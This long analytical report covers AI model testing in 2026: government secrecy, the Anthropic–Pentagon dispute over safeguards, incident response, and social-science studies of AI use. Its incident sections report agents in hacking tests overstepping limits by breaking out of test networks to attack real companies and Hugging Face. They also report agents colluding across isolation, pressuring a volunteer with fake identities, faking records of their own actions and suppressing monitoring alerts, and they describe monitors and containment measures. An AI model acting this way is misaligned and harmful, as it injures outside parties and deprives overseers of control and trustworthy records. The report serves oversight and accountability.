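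The public can learn little about the results. Gizmodo also reports that White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter questioning the reported ban. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a lawsuit over the secrecy. Some work is still published. FedScoop reports that DualChem came out under the centre's new name, and that its makers published models' scores but kept the questions from the models' developers.

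Results from classified tests can be hard to interpret when they become public. In June, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". Finding weaknesses and exploiting them are very different abilities, and the NSA declined to comment on which had occurred.

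Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that decisions made on secret grounds are hard to contest, even for developers. A company whose staff lack clearance may be unable to check why the NSA designated its model. Semafor's *View* replies that the aim is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, and that a state has good reason to keep such knowledge private. This justifies secrecy about particular flaws and targets, but it is a weaker defence of hiding the rules. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of days, the eligible models and the limits on what the government may do with those models.

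Britain's institute has published more while working with security agencies. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped with the Zero Energy range, yet UK AISI published detailed results and admitted the range's faults. It could do so because the network was simulated, whereas detailed results from a real government network would show attackers where to look. In hacking tests, a simulated network serves the same purpose as the NNSA's artificial prompts. The classified part of the British work is as closed as its American equivalent, and the public knows which agencies take part but very little about what they have found.

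### Examiner, customer and military user

The American government also buys the models it tests, and its soldiers and spies use them. The NSA has an interest in testing, buying and using them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's key role in the voluntary testing programme. According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*, the agency's deputy director was talking to developers about that programme while trying to acquire and deploy the newest systems faster. He didn't say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

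A model that finds software flaws can be used for attack as well as defence. With thirty days of early access, the NSA could warn hospitals and banks about the flaws, or exploit them first. The executive order requires terms on confidentiality and "use", which could restrict the agency to testing, but outsiders can't check whether they do while the framework is secret. The White House also told developers in August that the programme would exclude models with public weights, even though nobody can recall these after release.

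The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is an example of a customer's wishes conflicting with a developer's safeguards. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic sought exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable for them, and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of their rights.

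The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026, the day of the president's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Four days later he signed the formal decision under two separate laws, barring Anthropic's products from defence contracts. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that by early May the Pentagon had agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks. Despite the decision, the intelligence agencies continued to test their systems with Anthropic's Mythos.

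Anthropic sued in two courts, each of which dealt with one of the laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the California ruling required evidence of a hostile motive, which the government lacked. The Washington majority thought its statute required only a reasonable fear that the product might fail, while the dissenting judge would have required malice there too.

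The majority relied partly on Claude's refusals to help some researchers at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of most companies that sell AI models.

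A commander has good reason to reject a model that might refuse an order during a battle. But a refusal that passes a safeguard test can count as a defect when the military is buying the model. If the same department tests safeguards and buys models, a developer has to wonder whether strong safeguards will lose it contracts. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument in October, when they asked the full appeals court to rehear Anthropic's suit. They wrote that no company can promise safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still open, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to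 grant it.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department that blacklisted Anthropic also decides which models fall under the testing programme. Similarly, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its own testing centre then approved the repair that ended them. Nothing public suggests that either body falsified a result. But a developer would have more reason to tell testers about a weakness if they had a written duty to keep it from the officials who buy models or punish companies, except where public safety required disclosure.

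The American government has been moving the other way. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials from the testing centre would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The White House cited coordination problems as a reason. Closer contact could speed up the response to a dangerous finding, but it would make the people who measure a risk less independent of those who decide whether to admit it.

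### What a security focus leaves out

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A change in Britain lends some support to his concern, since its institute dropped bias as a subject when it added "security" to its name.

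Defenders of the focus on national security can answer that governments should do the work nobody else can. A university can test whether a model treats job applicants unfairly, but it can't test a model's knowledge of warhead design. On this view, the few officials with security clearances would be wasting their time if they worked on questions that others can study in the open.

This is a good argument for how the NNSA should spend its time, but it is less convincing for CAISI and UK AISI, which have access to models before release, when universities usually don't. If these two bodies ignore discrimination or invasions of privacy, outsiders may find the problems only after millions of people have used the product. Some harms to civil rights also come from the security agencies' own use of AI. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about mass surveillance, and an agency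 that wants to use a model for that purpose is badly placed to judge the harm.

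## Containing tests and investigating incidents

Testers use simulated networks so that a hacking test can't damage a real one. In 2026, several tests reached real systems anyway. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part and had no contract with the developer or the evaluator.

### Why a test can harm outsiders

Testers running a hacking test instruct the agent to attack a target. Because they switch off the classifiers and make the targets look real, an agent that reaches the internet by mistake has the skill and the instructions to do harm, and may have no clear sign that it should stop. Testers repeat these tests thousands of times, so even a rare accident is likely to happen eventually.

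Impossible tasks add to the danger, because an agent that can't succeed in the intended way looks for another. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, when they attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's makers that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the flaw the task specifies. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

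Organisations running a joint test each control only part of what keeps outsiders safe. The developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off, the evaluator often builds the network, and either may write the agent's instructions. Each can easily assume that the other has checked whether the network is sealed.

### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in an environment that belonged to Irregular. Claude had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompt said that there was no internet access, but there was, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models broke into three real organisations:

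- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

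The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found all three in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had caused the incidents. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. ITPro also names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents involving Meta and OpenAI.

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute's security staff discovered the activity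 on 28 July, three days after it began, when their general monitoring flagged unusual traffic.

Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. This rate isn't comparable with the much lower one in Anthropic's review, because the institute's runs were not independent. Most of the institute's 19 cases came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

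OpenAI ran its test without a partner. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, and the agents also compromised login details on four other platforms. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

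It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face attack was a stunt, since the victim had called in the police before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

### What the partners should settle before a test

A written scope states which targets the agent may attack, what it may do to them and which networks it may use. UK AISI had not told its agents what was forbidden online, and Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). If the statement of fact is wrong, the model may treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction still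 applies when someone has misconfigured the network.

Testers should also confirm that the task can be solved within the scope. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't. But clear rules and solvable tasks aren't enough. Some of the institute's agents went outside the scope even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly, and OpenAI's agents did so despite being told to use only the specified flaw.

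Both partners therefore need to check that the network is sealed. Otherwise an open connection can go unnoticed, as it did at Anthropic and Irregular until July. Anthropic now wants hacking tests to run by default with no outside connection except the one to the model, and wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs, the model should also look for weaknesses in the test environment under close human supervision. If the developer and the evaluator each do their own check, they are more likely to catch a false assumption made by either side.

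A sealed network makes a test less realistic and keeps agents from downloading tools they need. UK AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The institute now requires a specific reason for granting access and is building finer controls into its cyber ranges, which might, for example, let agents download approved tools but not post messages. This is a sensible compromise, although no network control is certain to hold. OpenAI's environment was meant to be isolated, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee agents will stay inside their test environments.

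Live monitoring is the next defence, and UK AISI's three-day delay shows why it is needed. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally used automated tools to review a sample of transcripts afterwards. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic has since built a classifier that monitors for attempts to leave the environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

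That person needs the authority to stop the whole test. UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face until it cut off their access. In a joint test, the developer can withdraw the model and the evaluator can shut down the network. Each should name someone who can do so at any hour without the other's permission.

The partners also need to know whom to warn. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, but three days later it was still trying to reach one of those organisations. The partners cannot list every possible victim in advance, but a useful contact list would include the large platforms that an agent is likely to reach, the police and the national cyber security agency, and would name the partner responsible for contacting them. UK AISI worked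 with GitHub, which its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users they had contacted. Out-Law reports that UK AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

Liability is harder to settle. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", while noting that both companies could have prevented the incidents. This avoids an argument about blame, but it doesn't determine who would pay if a victim sued. A contract could require the evaluator to pay for harm caused by its failure to seal a network as promised, and the developer to pay for harm caused by false information it gave about the model or its safeguards. Both could carry insurance. The contract would bind only the evaluator and the developer, so a victim could still sue either of them.

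### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed the incident. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their data, which brought the total to six days. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

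The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the question about the benchmark. It also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs. By comparison, an air accident investigator such as the US National Transportation Safety Board decides the scope of its own inquiry and can compel evidence.

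Within these limits, OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But it could not search OpenAI's infrastructure itself or query the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

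The return visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team could use these to study how the attackers behaved, but could learn much less from them about agents that saw the plan and did something else. In mid-August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, although most transcripts had small gaps.

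Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, so the investigators left much of the work to AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught several serious errors in the agents' work. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third described a plainly malicious act in misleadingly mild terms. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

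They also used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that supplied the other 5% or so of the attackers, for this work. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a useful check, though OpenAI would have to let it read confidential records. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem.

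The transcripts were not fully reliable, because in at least 7% of them an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The fakes the team found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the team might have missed more skilful ones.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, and the team paraphrased others. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They stand by their findings but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. This shows the pressure on evaluators who hope to be invited back.

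Mother Jones fairly wrote that the result was "not exactly a complete study", and the investigators themselves call their answers preliminary. The evidence is strongest on what the agents wrote to one another, because the messages survive, and weaker on their motives. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked, whereas early reports said they wanted to steal the test's answers. This conclusion depends more on interpreting the models' reasoning, the task on which the AI readers were least reliable.

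### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. As The Decoder describes it, developers would log every incident and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. They would ask how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause.

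| What METR's proposal asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | None, since training was out of scope |
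| If possible, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigation could therefore establish much of what happened, but not why the models had become willing to do it. METR had expected a narrow first inquiry to supply basic facts quickly, and this one published its findings within a month. But those facts can't show whether OpenAI's repairs will work. Determining that would take a further investigation with access to the training data. Charnock and colleagues argue for agreeing on such access before an incident.

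Anthropic's changing account of its incidents shows why a developer's first explanation needs outside review. On 30 July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also named two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It has added a test with a deliberately faulty task that has no permitted solution. Anthropic and UK AISI both said they planned independent reviews with METR.

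### Suspended tests and new conditions

After the incidents, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models. Reuters reports that the pause lasted "several weeks" and ended by 31 August. Anthropic halted its internal tests only briefly, so for part of that time it could test its models' hacking ability while outside evaluators could not. A pause was reasonable while known faults remained, but a long pause removes the independent check at a time when the developer's own controls have failed.

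Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and live monitoring. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. The rules address real failures, and Anthropic says it follows them too, but they also give it more influence over how outsiders test its models. An evaluator that found the rules too restrictive would need a way to dispute them, and a safety institute would be a better judge than the company under test.

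### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance (a danger to the public at large) and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he considers the company's safety promises deceptive.

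*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". California wants a court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, and seeks $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, though a court might count violations differently. The court orders, and the state's demand that OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue, could therefore matter much more than the penalties.

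OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Other companies' incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread but don't show that its precautions were adequate.

The suit also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, but withholding information is also legally risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of hiding the true extent of the problem.

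The case concerns tests that OpenAI ran itself, so it may not settle who is responsible in a joint test. But if the court accepts that poor monitoring of a test can be a public nuisance, other plaintiffs could try the same argument against an evaluator that controls the network. A small non-profit could hardly afford to defend such a suit, and might stop running hacking tests unless the developer or an insurer agreed to cover the cost.

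## Social scientists and the spread of AI use

Most of AI's effects, good and bad, depend on how people use it, although an AI agent that breaks out of a test can do harm without a user. A model's test score doesn't measure how people will use it. A developer may not offer the public everything its model can do. People who could use the model may choose not to, and those who do may get no better results than before. Social scientists therefore distinguish between a model's ability, availability, adoption and effect.

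| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Why the next stage may not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | What can the model do under good conditions? | Benchmarks and simulated networks | The developer restricts the model or keeps it private |
| Availability | Who can get it, at what price and with which safeguards? | Release terms and prices | People don't know about it, trust it or need it |
| Adoption | Who uses it, how often and for what? | Surveys and usage records | Users ask poor questions, or another step holds up the work |
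| Effect | What changes compared with a world without it? | Randomised trials and data on output | |

Diffusion, which covers the availability and adoption of AI, can matter as much as ability. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. The economists behind them stress that they are not forecasts. In the modest scenario, AI affects a fifth of the economy's tasks, and people use it in a fifth of the cases it could handle. If all tasks were the same size, AI would play a part in only 4% of the work. GDP in this scenario would be 1.6% higher than without AI, compared with 32.4% higher in the extreme scenario.

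### Evaluation as social measurement

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell made an early case for studying people as well as models. Developers train models on human judgements, so models can pick up people's biases. One proposed remedy is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Debate works only if true arguments are usually the most convincing. Irving and Askell suspected that it would help judges above some threshold of ability see past their biases, but would make weaker judges' errors worse. They proposed experiments with people in place of the AI systems, so that researchers need not wait for better models. Most machine learning researchers have no training in designing such experiments.

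Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and treat the evaluation of generative AI as a form of social measurement. Social scientists have spent decades measuring ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. The same is true of a model's reasoning or the harm it does. Suppose testers want to know how often a model demeans social groups:

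1. They define the concept. This means choosing the groups and stating which observable features count, such as comparing people to animals or to a disease.
2. They turn each feature into an indicator, such as the number of times it occurs in an answer, and decide how to combine the indicators.
3. They build an instrument, such as instructions for human annotators, and apply it to a sample of answers.
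4. They check whether the results are valid.

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity. *Content validity* concerns whether the indicators cover the concept. People with disabilities might point out that the indicators leave out calling them "inspirational". For *convergent validity*, testers compare the results with those of another instrument for the same concept. For *discriminant validity*, they check that the instrument isn't merely detecting hostile language. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the results. If a developer blocks everything the instrument flags, it may silence people who want help writing about their own experience of abuse.

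According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often jump from a vague idea to a set of test questions, so nobody can say exactly what the score measures. Some researchers object that the full procedure takes too much time. The objection has some merit for hacking tests, because anyone can see whether an agent took control of a simulated network. But the test's validity as a measure of danger to a real company depends on what the simulation left out.

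### How fast are firms adopting AI?

The US Census Bureau's business survey shows how much the choice of indicator can affect measured AI use. In late 2025, about 10% of firms said they used AI when the bureau asked about its use in producing goods or services. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and about 18% said they used it. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements could reasonably have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

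Most of the 80% rise between the two figures, which were taken a few months apart, probably came from the change in wording. Suppose the broader question gives 20% six months later (an invented figure). A chart that mixed the questions would show adoption doubling in well under a year. The broader question alone would show a rise from 18% to 20%, and at that pace adoption would take more than three years to double.

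Statisticians can avoid the problem by asking a random half of firms the old question and the other half the new one for several months. The gap between the two halves would show the effect of the wording. Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 is a worse solution because it is accurate only if the gap was always the same size.

Even the broader question measures only part of adoption. A firm where one employee drafts emails with AI counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI. Counting firms also gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Measuring how many jobs AI is changing requires the share of workers who use it and the share of their tasks it affects.

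### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A randomised trial can measure the effect of access to AI because participants are assigned to use it at random. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

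The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

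The trial had so few successes that it could have detected only a large effect, so its result does not prove that AI gives novices no help. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant difference on the trial's own test. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

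More sensitive measures suggest some benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

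The models gave only a small benefit despite scoring well on biology benchmarks. This may be because novices do not know what to ask or do not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

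The trial left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The models were also old by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

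### A contest in persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study in large numbers, because a conversation takes minutes and needs no laboratory. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were chatting with. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

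AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than randomly recruited people did. It moved them 5.6 points further than the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 4.6 further than elite debaters, including four world champions. Many of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. They didn't improve significantly, and the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they did.

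AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

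Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Irving and Askell worried about weak judges like these. In a debate, however, a second AI could have pointed out the false claims.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers about 7 pence.

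Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation with an AI is therefore unlikely to change many votes months later, but the researchers didn't test the effect of talking to the same persuasive system every day.

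The participants were also paid to take part, and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, much longer than many people would spend with a political chatbot. UK AISI funded the research and employs several of the researchers, and its policy prevents them from sharing most of the transcripts. This restriction is reasonable because the transcripts contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. But outsiders can recalculate the results only from the data the team extracted, so they can't check most of the automated fact-checking against the original conversations.

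### What usage records show

Experiments measure how AI affects people who have agreed to use it in a set way, so researchers need developers' records to see what people choose to do with it. OpenAI staff and academic economists worked together on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in poorer countries. An automated system sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80%, and programming was a small share. Use outside work grew from 53% to 73% of the total in about a year.

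Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, gives a different picture because Claude has different users. About 30% of respondents to the survey published with its June edition (Anthropic, 2026) worked in computing and mathematics, which is close to those fields' share of Claude's use but far above their 4% share of American jobs. Findings about how people use Claude or ChatGPT therefore do not describe how people use AI in general. Use also varies greatly between countries. In an earlier edition, Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its population, and Nigeria 0.2 times.

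The sampling period can also distort the results. Anthropic based the March 2026 edition of the index on a single week of conversations in February. For the June edition, it sampled conversations every day and found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On 14 April, just before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample could easily miss such a peak or make it look like the normal level.

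Anthropic also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage records. Those who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. Confident people may delegate more, however, so this doesn't show that delegation improves anyone's prospects. The survey also left out infrequent users and everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who may have lost work because others use it.

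Developers use their own models to classify these conversations. For its January edition, Anthropic asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude had been. A model may rate its own work too highly, and a transcript doesn't show what the user did afterwards. If Claude writes a program that nobody ever runs, it may still classify the conversation as a success.

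### From more code to more software

To find out whether such successes lead to anything, researchers have to follow the work after the chat ends. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the output of more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a *matched event study*, which compares people before and after they start using a tool with similar people who haven't started.

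Programmers save their work in units called commits. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of finished releases rose by only about 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

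Their explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and test it. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value near zero means that each is of little use without the other. A simple version of such a model gives output as

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the work AI does, *H* is the work people do, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. The equal weights are an assumption. If both start at 1 and *A* rises by 180% to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by no more than 26% unless people also did more.

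The study has weaknesses that a randomised trial would avoid. Programmers may adopt a new tool just as they begin an ambitious project, and would then have written more code anyway. A commit can also change one line or a thousand, so agents that save their work more often would appear more productive. These problems affect the 180% figure more than the conclusion that little of the extra code reached users.

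Anthropic's study of its own staff suggests the same bottleneck. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the company's AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond.

### What the findings change in tests and safeguards

Uplift trials should include a group of experienced AI users who are new to biology. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that Claude users get better results the longer they have used it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, adds that people with at least six months' experience succeeded more often even after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model and the country. Part of this gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. Still, the participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had only four hours of training, and a patient attacker could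 practise for months. Better elicitation of the model would not replace this group, because the trial also measures what people fail to ask for.

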